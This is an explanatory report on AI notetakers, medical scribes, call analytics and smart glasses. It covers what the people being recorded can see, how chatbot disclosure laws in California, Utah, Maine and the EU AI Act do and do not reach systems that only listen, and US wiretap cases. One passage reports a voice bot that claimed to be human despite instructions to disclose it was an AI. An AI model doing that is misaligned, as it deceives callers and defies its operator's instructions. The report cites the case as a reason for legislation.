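# What listening, recording and summarising AI must disclose to the people it observes

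## What does passive AI do, and what can the people around it see?

A passive AI system records, transcribes, analyses or summarises people without conversing with them. The most familiar example is the AI notetaker, which turns a meeting into a transcript and a summary. Other systems draft a doctor's notes from a consultation, score a sales team's calls, or film the street through a pair of glasses. Chatbots do converse with people, and a growing number of laws require the companies behind them to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. But the people whose words a notetaker processes may never learn that it was running, and neither law nor etiquette has settled what warning or chance to refuse they are owed.

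In this report, the *user* is the person or organisation that switches the system on. The *vendor* is the company that supplies it and usually receives the captured data. An *observed person* is anyone whose speech, image or behaviour the system captures, whether or not they use it. A *bystander* is an observed person who takes no part in the conversation or activity that the user meant to capture. Suppose a project manager runs a notetaker on a video call with a builder, who is at home. The manager is the user, the notetaker's maker is the vendor, and the builder is an observed person. The builder's partner is on the phone in the next room, loudly enough for the microphone to pick up, and is both an observed person and a bystander.

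### One remark, from microphone to model

Midway through the call the builder says, "I doubt the supplier will make the March date."

*Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two usual ways for a notetaker to get a meeting's audio. It can join the meeting as a participant or connect to the meeting platform through a programming interface. A notetaker can also capture audio on the user's own computer. Granola explains in *Security, privacy, and how it all works* that its app takes audio from the user's microphone and the computer's sound output, and adds no bot to the call.

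What the builder can see depends largely on how the AI captures the call. A notetaker that joins the call appears by name in the attendee list. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Zoom and Google Meet tell people when recording is under way, but that some meeting software does not make a notetaker's presence clear. If the AI captures the call on the manager's laptop, the builder may see nothing. *Why Granola doesn't use a bot*, by Granola's founders Pedregal and Stephenson, acknowledges that the app "isn't automatically visible to other participants". Granola can post an automatic message in the meeting chat and put a watermark on the user's video, but somebody on the manager's side has to turn these features on. The app also reminds its user to ask permission.

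Speech recognition then converts the sound to text, often on a remote server. Granola names Deepgram and Assembly among its transcription providers and OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms whose models write its summaries, and it says Amazon hosts the data it keeps. A doubt about a supplier, voiced to one manager, can therefore pass through four companies' systems without the builder seeing any of it. Hedy, another vendor, points out that transcription, analysis and storage can each run either on the user's own hardware or on someone else's. That makes eight possible arrangements, and the builder can't tell which one is in use.

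A transcript is of limited use until it shows who spoke. Engineers call the process of working this out diarization. Typically the software cuts the audio into stretches, computes a set of numbers to describe the voice in each, and groups the stretches with similar numbers. This is easier on a video call when each participant's sound arrives as a separate stream. It is much harder in a shared room, and *Jarvis* (2026), a paper on an experimental meeting agent, identifies separating the speakers there as the bottleneck. The builder's line may end up under the builder's name, under "Speaker 2", or under the wrong person's name, and only someone who reads the transcript will find out which.

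Next, a large language model condenses the transcript into a recap and a list of tasks. It can easily drop a hedge, turning "I doubt the supplier will make it" into "supplier will miss March". In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 32% of the 141 doctors who used such software said that it made errors often or always. Most errors were minor, and they were most frequent in consultations with several people present. The doctor at least reads the draft, whereas the builder sees the summary only if the manager shares it, and Granola keeps notes private to the user by default.

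The vendor and the user decide how long the remark is kept. Granola deletes the audio once it has transcribed it, but keeps notes and transcripts indefinitely unless the user deletes them or the user's organisation has set a limit. Otter, a leading notetaker company, says in its *Data retention policy* that it keeps personal information "for as long as necessary" for its stated purposes, which sets no fixed period. Wispr Flow says in its *Notetaker* documentation that it normally keeps uploaded audio for seven days. Deleting the audio early protects the builder's voice, but it also removes the only record anyone could use to check the transcript for errors.

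The vendor may also use the remark to train its models. Practice varies widely. Microsoft tells customers who use its Teams meeting recaps that it uses none of their data for training. Granola trains on anonymised data unless the user opts out, though training is off by default for enterprise customers. After a meeting, Otter asks users to tick a box if they will let it manually review recordings to refine its training data. eWeek reported in *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* that the company leaves users to obtain everyone else's permission, an arrangement that plaintiffs are now challenging in a US federal court. Where an opt-out exists, it is in the manager's settings, so the builder, who has no account, cannot use it.

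The usual signals to the person speaking, then, cover only the capture of their speech. The speaker can't see transcription, attribution, storage or training, even when the notetaker has a name and a tile on the screen.

### The main kinds of system

Notetakers that join meetings as a visible participant have spread partly because they are visible. *Otter at $100M ARR*, a Sacra report for investors, credits Otter's growth to a "viral bot-in-meeting effect", in which everyone on the call sees the product. Otter now has over 40 million users and has transcribed more than a billion meetings, according to its press release *Otter.ai Names Alex Gay Chief Marketing Officer*. Morrison Foerster notes that some systems let any participant pause or stop the transcription, while others let only the host or the subscriber do so.

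Notetakers that capture sound on the user's device do the same job as meeting bots without adding an attendee to the call. They also work in face-to-face meetings, which a bot cannot join. Pedregal and Stephenson call meeting bots "incredibly awkward", but seeing the bot on the call is how the other people find out that an AI is taking notes.

The best current figure for exposure to notetakers comes from an online survey of 500 employed Americans, which the law firm Kolmogorov Law commissioned in July 2026 and KEYT published in *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings*. A third (33.4%) said that a notetaker had been present in their work meetings, and another 22.4% could not say whether anyone had recorded them. Of the 167 who had met a notetaker, 34.7% said that someone had always asked their permission first. The sample is small, and the sponsor sells legal advice, which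 gives it an interest in a high figure. However, people can report only the notetakers they noticed, so the survey will have missed most tools running on a colleague's laptop. Far fewer people run these tools than encounter them. In a Gallup survey of US workers, charted by Voronoi, only 12% of those who used AI in their jobs used meeting assistants or transcription tools.

An ambient scribe is an AI notetaker for medical consultations. A microphone captures the consultation, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model drafts a structured note that the clinician reviews and signs (Meijer and de Jong, 2026, *Transforming Cardiology with AI*). American hospitals have adopted scribes very quickly. A national survey of 2,203 hospitals found that 73% had ambient documentation in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at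 US hospitals*). A hospital counts if only some of its clinicians use a scribe, so the share of consultations with one may be lower. In a January 2026 survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, 29% of physicians used voice-based documentation such as scribes, up from 20% the previous April. Among British general practitioners, the share was 14% in August 2025.

Call analysis applies the same pipeline to sales and customer-service calls, and adds coaching for the staff and statistics for their managers. Sacra names Gong as the leader in call recording and puts its annual recurring revenue at $298 million at the end of 2024. The person on the other end often gets one sentence of warning. Granola advises its customers that a vague "this call may be recorded" may not give people enough information to understand what is happening.

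*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) lists cameras, microphones, motion sensors and eye trackers among the components that now fit into ordinary-looking glasses. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports that the company sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025, including the Ray-Ban Meta line. *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research's finding that shipments in the first half of 2026 rose 263% on a year earlier. Counterpoint also found that 96% of those glasses had no display and that Meta made 94% of those without one, or about nine in ten of all the glasses shipped. *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (Engage, 2026) gives 4.2 million units for the same half-year, growth of 127% and a Meta share of 81.3%. Presumably the two counts use different definitions of the category.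 In both, Meta makes most of the glasses, so its choices about a small recording light largely determine what a passer-by can see.

Always-on wearables are pendants, pins and wristbands whose microphones may run through much of the wearer's day. They make it harder to define a bystander, because a wearer who records everything did not set out to capture any particular conversation. A smart speaker stays in one place and sends audio to the vendor only after detecting a wake word, although it can mistake a similar-sounding phrase for one. Speakers and glasses converse with their owners, but they are passive systems to a dinner guest or a stranger on the train, and this report considers them in that role.

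### What a tape recorder never did

A tape recorder also records people without talking to them, and society has lived with tape recorders for decades, so one might reasonably ask what is different about passive AI.

The first change is that the product is text. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Bussewitz that text is cheaper to store and easier to search than hours of video. Someone looking for the builder's doubt on a tape would have to listen to the tape, but could find it in three years of transcripts by typing "March date". *What is an AI Notetaker?*, a guide by the vendor Fireflies, advertises connectors that also let outside models such as GPT or Claude query a customer's meeting archive.

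Software can also add things that nobody said. The same guide promises sentiment analysis and each person's share of the talking time, so that a user can see at a glance whether "the client seems unhappy". A tape preserves an irritable tone, whereas a sentiment score puts an interpretation of that tone on a dashboard. The builder, who expressed a doubt about a supplier but no feelings, has no chance to dispute the score.

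A *voiceprint* is a biometric profile of the characteristics that distinguish one person's voice from another's, comparable to a fingerprint. Chris Pluymers, a lawyer whom Bussewitz interviewed, said that many notetakers create one for each speaker to tell "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2". A voiceprint that is discarded when the meeting ends does little more than sort the transcript, but one that the vendor keeps and links to a name can identify the builder in the next meeting, or in a stranger's. According to Wispr Flow's documentation, deleting a meeting also deletes its "speaker-identification data", so at least some vendors keep such data for a time. Banks use voiceprints to verify customers by telephone, and a customer whose voiceprint leaks cannot change their voice as they would a password.

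Finally, a notetaker usually sends the conversation to a vendor, on terms the observed person has never seen, whereas a tape could stay with its owner. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, warns that contracts with broad licences often allow the use of customer content for "product improvement" or "model development", and that loose references to "aggregated" data may let a vendor keep and sell information about how often people meet and how they interact. Justin Daniels, a corporate attorney, told Bussewitz that a conversation with a client may lose its legal privilege if the data go elsewhere, and that he says nothing substantive until the notetaker is off.

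### Notice and consent

*Observation notice* means telling a person that a system is recording or analysing them. A message in the meeting chat that transcription has started is notice, but it is not consent. Granola says in its own guidance that the chat message and the watermark "give notice, not agreement".

*Implied consent* is agreement that others infer from conduct. In *Jarvis*, for example, the agent appears in the list of attendees under its own name, and its designers treat anyone who joins a meeting where it is disclosed as having consented. *Express consent* is agreement that the person states, as when the manager asks, "Are you comfortable with me transcribing this?" and the builder says yes. Either kind of consent can be more or less informed. According to Granola's guidance, informed consent requires that people know before the conversation begins that a notetaker is present,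 what it keeps, how long it keeps it, and who will have access.

Recording laws differ in whose consent they require. Under a *one-party consent* rule, which US federal law generally follows, one participant's agreement is enough, so the manager can record the call without telling the builder. Under an *all-party consent* rule, as in California, everyone on the call must agree, including the builder. Only 35% of the workers in the Kolmogorov Law survey already knew that some states have such a rule. Even under a one-party rule, the manager's consent doesn't cover the telephone call in the room next to the builder's, because only the two people on that call can consent to its recording.

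## Why must chatbots say they are AI, and why does that duty not reach systems that only listen?

Suppose the builder had typed a question into the supplier's website instead of taking the manager's call, and a chatbot had answered. The law in a growing number of places would have required somebody to disclose that the answer came from a machine. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 American states that had passed such laws by June 2026, and Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since 2 August 2026. These laws require an *AI-identity disclosure*, which tells a person that they are dealing with an AI and not a human. They usually don't cover the notetaker on the manager's laptop, although it may capture far more of what the builder says than the chatbot would.

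### What triggers the American laws

The oldest of the main American examples is SB 1001, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), which took effect in July 2019. It applies only when someone uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California, intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The purpose must be to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. An operator who makes it clear that the account is a bot is not liable. A notetaker falls well outside these conditions, because it sells the builder nothing and, if it joins the call at all, usually does so under its own name.

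By 2025 some California legislators thought the law too narrow. In *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the main worry in 2018 had been bots that swayed shoppers and voters, but generative AI had since produced bots that could pass for human in many other settings. The committee cited a study of 1,000 people, most of whom could not tell a bot's social media posts from a person's. It also described a mock call from a dermatology office in which a voice bot made by Bland AI readily claimed to be human, despite instructions to disclose that it was an AI.

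The bill before the committee, AB 410, would have required every bot, whatever its purpose, to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. The Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2, but LegiScan's *Bots* (2025) records that it stalled in a Senate committee that August. Even AB 410 would have required disclosure only to a person with whom the bot "interacts", so it would not have covered a notetaker that ran silently through the builder's call.

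Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks whether they are talking to a human or a machine. People in licensed occupations must disclose the AI prominently when a client's interaction with it is "high-risk", even if the client doesn't ask. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* gives accountants, psychologists and nurses as examples. The state can fine an offender up to $2,500 for each violation.

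Utah's law was broader when first enacted, requiring licensed occupations to disclose generative AI at the start of every consumer interaction. According to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored both the original law and the 2025 amendments, noted that the original wording covered many businesses whose use of AI was unlikely to do consumers much harm.

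Utah's definition of a "high-risk" interaction comes closer than the other American rules to addressing the concerns that passive AI raises, because it treats the collection of sensitive data as a reason for disclosure. An interaction is high-risk if it involves collecting health, financial or biometric data, or if it involves personal advice on which someone might base a significant decision. An ambient scribe collects health data in every consultation it records. However, the law does not cover scribes, because it applies only to generative AI "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer", and scribes do not simulate conversation.

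Maine's disclosure duty depends on the effect on the consumer. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies when a business uses a chatbot in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are engaging with a human being, even if the business intends no deception and the consumer never asks. The statute also covers "any other computer technology", which is broad enough to include a notetaker. But the notetaker falls outside the statute because the consumer's belief must be mistaken, and the builder correctly believes that they are engaging with a human being, since the manager is one. Maine House Democrats quote Representative Kuhn, the bill's sponsor, as saying that consumers deserve "open and honest communications in their customer service interactions", which again assumes that the machine is communicating with somebody.

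California's second law, SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. An operator that knows the user is a minor must always make this disclosure and, in a long conversation, repeat it at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that Oregon and Washington have passed companion-chatbot laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

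SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service or for "productivity and analysis related to source information", as well as stand-alone voice-activated speakers that sustain no relationship with their owners. Many notetakers let users ask questions about the transcript. That feature would presumably count as productivity and analysis, so the law would exclude these notetakers even though they converse.

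### Europe's four conditions

Article 50(1) of the AI Act is broader than these American rules. It applies even without an attempt to deceive, a sale or a question from the consumer. It binds the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name (roughly, the vendor). It does not bind the *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses the system, as Lexgo notes in its *AI & Transparency series*. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time they first interact with it. The duty does not cover some law-enforcement systems or cases where it is obvious that the system is an AI. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

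The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain when the duty applies. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote them to help national authorities enforce it. Their text, which the Commission approved on 20 July 2026 as an *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), sets four conditions that a system must all meet.

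The product must first be *an AI system*, which rules out ordinary out-of-office emails and chat windows that send fixed replies according to simple rules. A notetaker easily meets this condition.

The provider must also intend the system *to interact*. The European Commission takes this to mean a two-way exchange of information or actions with "a genuine conversational or responsive character". A person supplies something, such as a question, a spoken phrase or a physical action, and the system responds to it in context. A single question and answer is enough, and the system may start the exchange. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that "only passively collect data" and cannot engage in an exchange, such as a facial-recognition gate. The notetaker does not meet this condition, because it takes in the builder's remark but returns nothing to the builder.

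The interaction must be *direct*, meaning that the system itself communicates with the person, usually in near real time. If a customer-service agent reads an AI's suggestions and then talks to the caller, the caller is dealing with the agent. By the same reasoning, if the manager sends the AI's summary to the builder after the meeting, the builder has received it from the manager. However, the Commission warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the duty.

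Finally, the exchange must be *with natural persons*, meaning human beings. They need not be customers or account holders, so the builder would qualify if the notetaker ever addressed them. The duty does not apply when one company's software passes the transcript to another company's model, because no human takes part in that exchange.

The Commission's examples remove most of the remaining doubt about whether the duty reaches systems that only listen. Its list of systems outside the duty includes "automated translation or transcription tools" and the transcription of customer calls for behavioural analysis, which is much of what call-analysis software does. The list also includes spam filters, text autocompletion and simple route planners. Software that studies how a caller behaves is far more intrusive than autocompletion, but the test does not depend on intrusiveness.

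The boundary of the category is less clear. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a commentary on the earlier draft, remarked that the Commission had not defined being capable of exchanging information. The final text describes an interaction at some length, but it does not specify how much a recorder must respond before it becomes a conversational system. A notetaker that posts an automatic message in the meeting chat has communicated with the builder, but it has probably not interacted with them in the Commission's sense, because the message does not respond to anything the builder said.

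### What each disclosure is for

The European Commission, drawing on the Act's preamble, gives three purposes for the disclosure that Article 50(1) requires. It should enable people to make informed decisions about the system's outputs, keep them from relying on the system too heavily, and let them adjust how much they trust its outputs. All three purposes concern people who receive an output. If a customer asks a supplier's chatbot when the steel will arrive and gets the answer "March", the customer may hire a crew based on that answer and ought to know that a language model produced it.

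On the video call, the manager is in that position. The manager reads the recap and may wrongly conclude from it that the supplier will miss March, but already knows that an AI wrote it. The builder receives no output during the call, so cannot trust it too much. Telling the builder "you are interacting with an AI system" would even be misleading, because the builder is interacting with the manager. The builder lacks an observation notice, which would contain quite different information.

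| | AI-identity disclosure | Observation notice |
|---|---|---|
| What the person may not know | That the other party is a machine | That anything is recording or analysing them |
| What the disclosure must convey | What the other party is | That the system is there, what it captures, who receives the data and what they do with it |
| Who needs it | Whoever is in the exchange | Everyone within range, including bystanders |
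| Who has the facts | The vendor | The vendor and the user between them |
| What the person can do in response | Discount the answers or ask for a human | Hold back, object, ask the user to switch it off, or leave |

EU law can place the duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI on the vendor alone, partly because the disclosure is the same for every customer. The vendor can write it once and build it into the product. A single notice for an AI notetaker would often be wrong, because how long data is kept, whether it is used for training and who can access it depend on the product, the subscription and the settings.

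Disclosure is also harder to deliver when a system only listens. A chatbot can disclose that it is AI in the conversation itself. Software that records a laptop's sound output cannot notify the builder unless the vendor adds a way to do so or the manager speaks up, and it has no way to notify the builder's partner in the next room.

The timing of disclosure also matters more to an observed person than to a chatbot user. A builder who discovers the notetaker halfway through a call cannot take back what they have already said, whereas someone who learns halfway through a chat that they are talking to a machine can still discount its earlier answers.

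An observation notice could follow much of what the chatbot rules require on form. The European Commission considers it insufficient to disclose only in the terms and conditions that people are interacting with AI, to rely on a vague word such as "assistant", or to announce in general terms that a website's services use AI. For telephone calls, it suggests a spoken statement at the beginning. If the same standards applied to recording, "this call may be recorded" would probably be insufficient.

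### Products that both talk and listen

The line between interacting and listening is easy to apply to a product that does only one of them. Many products now do both.

Suppose the notetaker joins the builder's call as a visible participant and answers questions in the meeting chat. The builder types, "Which delivery date did we agree on last time?" and it replies from an earlier transcript. Article 50(1) applies because this is a direct, two-way exchange with a natural person. The vendor must make sure the builder knows the reply comes from an AI. Article 50(1) does not require it to tell the builder that the same software has been transcribing their speech for the past 40 minutes, or that it will keep the transcript. If the vendor lets only the manager ask questions, the builder no longer has any exchange with the system, so the vendor no longer has this duty to the builder, even though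 the system is still recording them.

The rule may still help the builder indirectly. The guidelines also cover *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks for someone. Because a provider cannot always predict when an agent will deal with a human, the guidelines require the provider to design it to disclose itself, and the person it acts for, wherever an interaction is reasonably likely. If a notetaker with an open chat function counts as such an agent, its vendor would be safest making it announce itself when it joins. A message such as "I am an AI assistant working for the manager, and you can ask me questions" would tell everyone on the call that an AI was present, including people who never type a word. But those people would find out only because the vendor had added a chat feature they did not use, and they would still have to guess whether the AI was recording them.

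The American laws would add little in this case. The notetaker is not used to sell anything by deception, so SB 1001 does not apply, and SB 243 excludes it as a productivity tool. The outcome under Maine's law would depend on whether a reasonable consumer could mistake the notetaker's replies for a human's, which is unlikely if it has a name such as "AI Notetaker". Even if Utah's law covered the product, it would generally require disclosure only when a consumer asked.

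A voice agent that also records presents the opposite problem, because it can meet the duty to say it is AI without mentioning the recording. Suppose a patient rings a clinic and an AI answers, asks about symptoms and books an appointment. Article 50(1) clearly covers the agent, and so does Utah's duty for licensed occupations if it collects health data as part of a licensed professional's services. The agent says at the start, "This is an AI-powered assistant", which meets the clinic's and vendor's duty to disclose that it is AI. The patient has heard nothing about a recording, a transcript or a vendor that may keep both. They might reasonably infer that a machine must process their words in order to answer, but not that the words will be kept after the call. Whether the recording needs their consent is a separate question of wiretap law, which US courts have considered in cases such as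 *Thompson v. SoundHound*.

The AI may then transfer the patient to a human receptionist and go on transcribing. The patient now hears a person and may well assume that the AI has gone, so they are less likely to suspect it than when it was talking to them. The patient received a disclosure during that earlier conversation, but Article 50(1) requires none once the AI is only listening, because their interaction with it is over. The European Commission suggests reminders in longer voice interactions, particularly when the AI's role changes. A transfer seems a natural occasion for one, but a reminder under Article 50(1) also concerns an interaction with an AI.

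### Is the line in the right place?

There is a good case for limiting the chatbot duty to systems that interact with people. A rule against passing off a machine as a person addresses a definite wrong and requires one short statement that a company can check and a regulator can enforce. Recording is a different wrong, which older laws already cover. The European Commission relies on this division in noting that data-protection notices serve a different objective from Article 50(1) and are unaffected by it. If every system that processed someone's words had to announce itself as an AI, people would get notices about spam filters and autocompletion as well as notetakers, and the Commission already worries about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often.

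Utah's decision to narrow its law gives this argument some support, since its legislature found that even a duty limited to conversational systems could reach too far. But it is weak evidence about notetakers. Senator Cullimore complained that the law burdened businesses whose chatbots did little harm. A legislature could answer a similar complaint about passive systems by limiting the duty to the harmful ones, as Utah did when it defined high-risk interactions.

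The case against exempting systems that only listen starts with lawmakers' own reasons for the chatbot duty. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that people who mistake a chatbot for a human would be less cautious about the personal information they share with it. The builder's mistake is different, but it leads to the same lack of caution. They speak freely about the supplier because they think that one manager is listening, and they might choose their words more carefully if they knew that software was keeping a searchable copy.

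Overreliance on an AI's output can also harm people other than its reader. If the recap turns the builder's doubt into a firm prediction and the manager cancels the order, the supplier loses business and the builder may get the blame. Article 50(1) is meant to protect readers from trusting an AI too much, and the manager already knows that an AI wrote the recap. The builder could have corrected the recap but does not know that it exists.

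The rule also gives vendors no incentive to make their notetakers visible. A vendor that lets everyone in the meeting question its notetaker takes on a duty to all of them, while a vendor whose software runs unseen on one participant's laptop owes the others nothing under the same provision. Companies may well have reasons other than avoiding this duty for building silent notetakers, as Granola's founders do.

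Supporters of this distinction can reply that wiretap and data-protection law should deal with silent recording. They are right that Article 50(1) should not be stretched to cover silent notetakers, because it would tell the builder that the notetaker is an AI when they need to know that it is recording. But their reply assumes that the other laws require disclosure everywhere, and a one-party consent rule gives the builder no right to be told.

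Under Article 50(3) of the AI Act, however, organisations that use emotion-recognition or biometric-categorisation systems must inform the people exposed to them, even if the systems never address anyone. EU legislators were therefore willing to require notice of observation when they thought the observation serious enough. A similar duty for notetakers would likewise fall on the manager's firm, which decides whether to record the call and can tell the builder.

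## When does US law require an AI listener to have consent?

Whether the manager may run a notetaker on the builder's call depends on laws from the 1960s, when lawmakers were worried about tapped telephone lines and hidden tape recorders. California enacted its Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) in 1967, and Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968. Neither law mentions AI, so judges have had to decide whether a company whose software transcribes a call is listening to it or merely supplying equipment to the person who switched the software on.

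Almost all the rulings so far come from the first stage of a lawsuit. When a company files a *motion to dismiss*, the judge assumes that every allegation in the complaint is true and decides whether the plaintiff would still lose. A plaintiff who defeats the motion has therefore won only the right to continue the suit. *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), an August alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, noted that no court had ruled on the merits in any of the suits against the notetaker companies Otter, Granola and Fireflies.

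### One participant's consent is enough under federal law

The Wiretap Act allows people to sue anyone who intentionally *intercepts* their communications or gets someone else to do it. Intercepting means acquiring the contents of a call or message with a device. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, the interception must happen while the communication is under way. Software that transcribes a live call meets this definition, but software that summarises a stored recording the next day may not. A successful plaintiff can claim $10,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is more.

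The Act exempts anyone who takes part in a communication or has a participant's prior consent, so the manager's agreement covers the vendor too.

The exemption does not apply if someone intercepts a communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a civil wrong, such as defamation or invasion of privacy. A manager who recorded the builder to blackmail them could not rely on the manager's own consent. Plaintiffs suing notetaker companies argue that the vendors also have a wrongful purpose, because they exploit private conversations. Barnes & Thornburg doubts this will work, because the Ninth Circuit requires a purpose other than the interception itself, and the torts these plaintiffs allege consist essentially of the recording. If secret recording counted as its own wrongful purpose, the one-party rule would protect hardly anyone who recorded in secret.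 The plaintiffs' best answer is that training a model on someone's speech, or building a voiceprint from it, is a further act that the vendor intended when it captured the speech.

Under a separate exception, companies that provide communication services don't "intercept" communications, as the Act defines it, when they use their equipment in the ordinary course of business. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied this exception to AI call analysis.

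Megan Lisota called her dental clinic several times over two years to ask about appointments. Heartland, which handles administration for dental clinics, had moved the clinics' phones to a system run by RingCentral. RingCentral's software transcribed and summarised calls as they happened and analysed callers' tone of voice. Lisota sued both companies, only under federal law, alleging that she had not known about this or agreed to it.

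Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the case in January 2026. Lisota argued that a clinic can make and receive calls without AI, and that RingCentral also used her calls to refine products for its other customers. Jenkins replied that RingCentral was selling an "AI-powered business communications platform", which it could not provide without listening in real time. She added that training its algorithms on the calls was at least "incidental" to that service. She distinguished earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had scanned private messages to target advertising, a purpose separate from delivering the messages. Because RingCentral had not intercepted anything, she concluded that Heartland had not procured an interception.

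This reasoning relies heavily on how RingCentral described its product to clinics. People who call a dentist have no reason to read that marketing, and a vendor could apparently enlarge its exemption by building more analysis into the product. Jenkins dismissed the claim without prejudice, so Lisota could try again, and other courts need not follow her decision. The exception also may not help a notetaker company. Lisota accepted that RingCentral was a telephone provider, but on the builder's call the meeting platform carries the conversation and the notetaker only listens to it. The notetaker's vendor would first have to persuade a court that it provides a communication service.

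The court in Jenkins did not decide who could have consented on the clinic's side. If Heartland's call centre had answered, Heartland would have been a participant and could have agreed to RingCentral's listening. If the clinic's own receptionist had answered, the companies would have needed the clinic's consent, and they could point only to the clinic's contract with Heartland and Heartland's contract with RingCentral. Neither side had argued whether those contracts were enough.

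### California's all-party rules

California requires every party's consent under several overlapping provisions. Section 631 of its Penal Code is the closest to a traditional wiretapping law. *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, divides the section into four clauses, which prohibit tapping a telephone line, learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties, using information obtained in either way, and helping or employing someone to do any of these things.

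People who take part in a conversation don't break the second clause by listening to it. A California appeals court explained in *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975) that it is never a secret to one party that the other is listening. But a participant who brings in an eavesdropper may break the fourth clause.

Section 632 prohibits using a device to record or eavesdrop on a *confidential* communication without everyone's consent, and it applies to participants as well as outsiders. California courts treat a conversation as confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, even if the subject isn't intimate. In *Taylor*, the plaintiff ordered a pizza from Domino's by telephone and gave her name, address and credit card number to an AI voice assistant from ConverseNow. Judge Susan Illston allowed her claims under both sections to proceed, as Duane Morris' *Northern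 District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports.

Section 632.7 covers the recording of calls that involve a mobile or cordless telephone. It applies whether or not the conversation is confidential, and *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) points out that this makes it much easier for a plaintiff to use. The California Supreme Court held in *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021) that the section applies to participants in a call as well as third parties.

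| Provision | What it prohibits | Can a participant break it? | Must the conversation be confidential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting a live call without any participant's consent | Only with a criminal or tortious purpose | No |
| CIPA section 631 | Learning the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent | Not by listening, but possibly by helping an outsider to listen | No |
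| CIPA section 632 | Recording or eavesdropping with a device without everyone's consent | Yes | Yes |
| CIPA section 632.7 | Recording a mobile or cordless call without everyone's consent | Yes | No |

California's CIPA allows a plaintiff to claim $5,000 for each violation without proving financial loss, so a company that transcribes millions of calls has good reason to fear a class action. Connecticut also requires the consent of all parties to a telephone conversation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*.

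### Is the vendor a tool or an eavesdropper?

Under section 631, the vendor's liability depends on whether it counts as a third party. If the notetaker is just the manager's tool, the only person listening to the builder is the manager, who may listen as a participant in the conversation. If the vendor is a third party, it needs consent from both the builder and the manager.

Judges begin with two cases from before the internet. In *Rogers*, a man taped his own telephone conversation and later played the tape to other people. The court found no violation of section 631, because a participant had made the recording. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone listen secretly to her telephone conversation with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court allowed his claim against the listener, even though she had invited the listener. It distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards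 and relaying it live to an "unannounced second auditor", which could be "a person or mechanical device". A cloud notetaker resembles both the tape recorder in *Rogers*, because it makes a record for a participant, and the listener in *Ribas*, because another company receives the words as people speak them.

Some judges apply the *extension test*, treating a vendor as an extension of its customer unless the plaintiff alleges that the vendor used the captured data for its own purposes. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a company called FullStory recorded visitors' clicks and keystrokes on Noom's website so that Noom could replay them. The plaintiffs didn't allege that FullStory had used the data itself, so the judge compared FullStory's software to the tape recorder in *Rogers*.

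Other courts apply the *capability test*, under which a vendor is a third party if it can use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does. *Ambriz v. Google* is the best-known application of this test to AI. The plaintiffs had called companies whose customer service ran on Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. The software can answer calls itself, or transcribe a caller's conversation with a human agent and suggest replies to the agent. The plaintiffs alleged that they had never agreed to let Google transcribe or analyse what they said.

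In February 2025, the judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, explains why. Section 631 already has a clause about using information, and requiring a plaintiff to prove use under the other clauses would make that clause redundant. Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if its business customer gave permission. The judge considered this enough to infer that Google was capable of using the data that way. Google also argued that its software had done the listening and that software is not a "person" covered by the statute. The judge answered that Google is legally a person and had acted through its technology.

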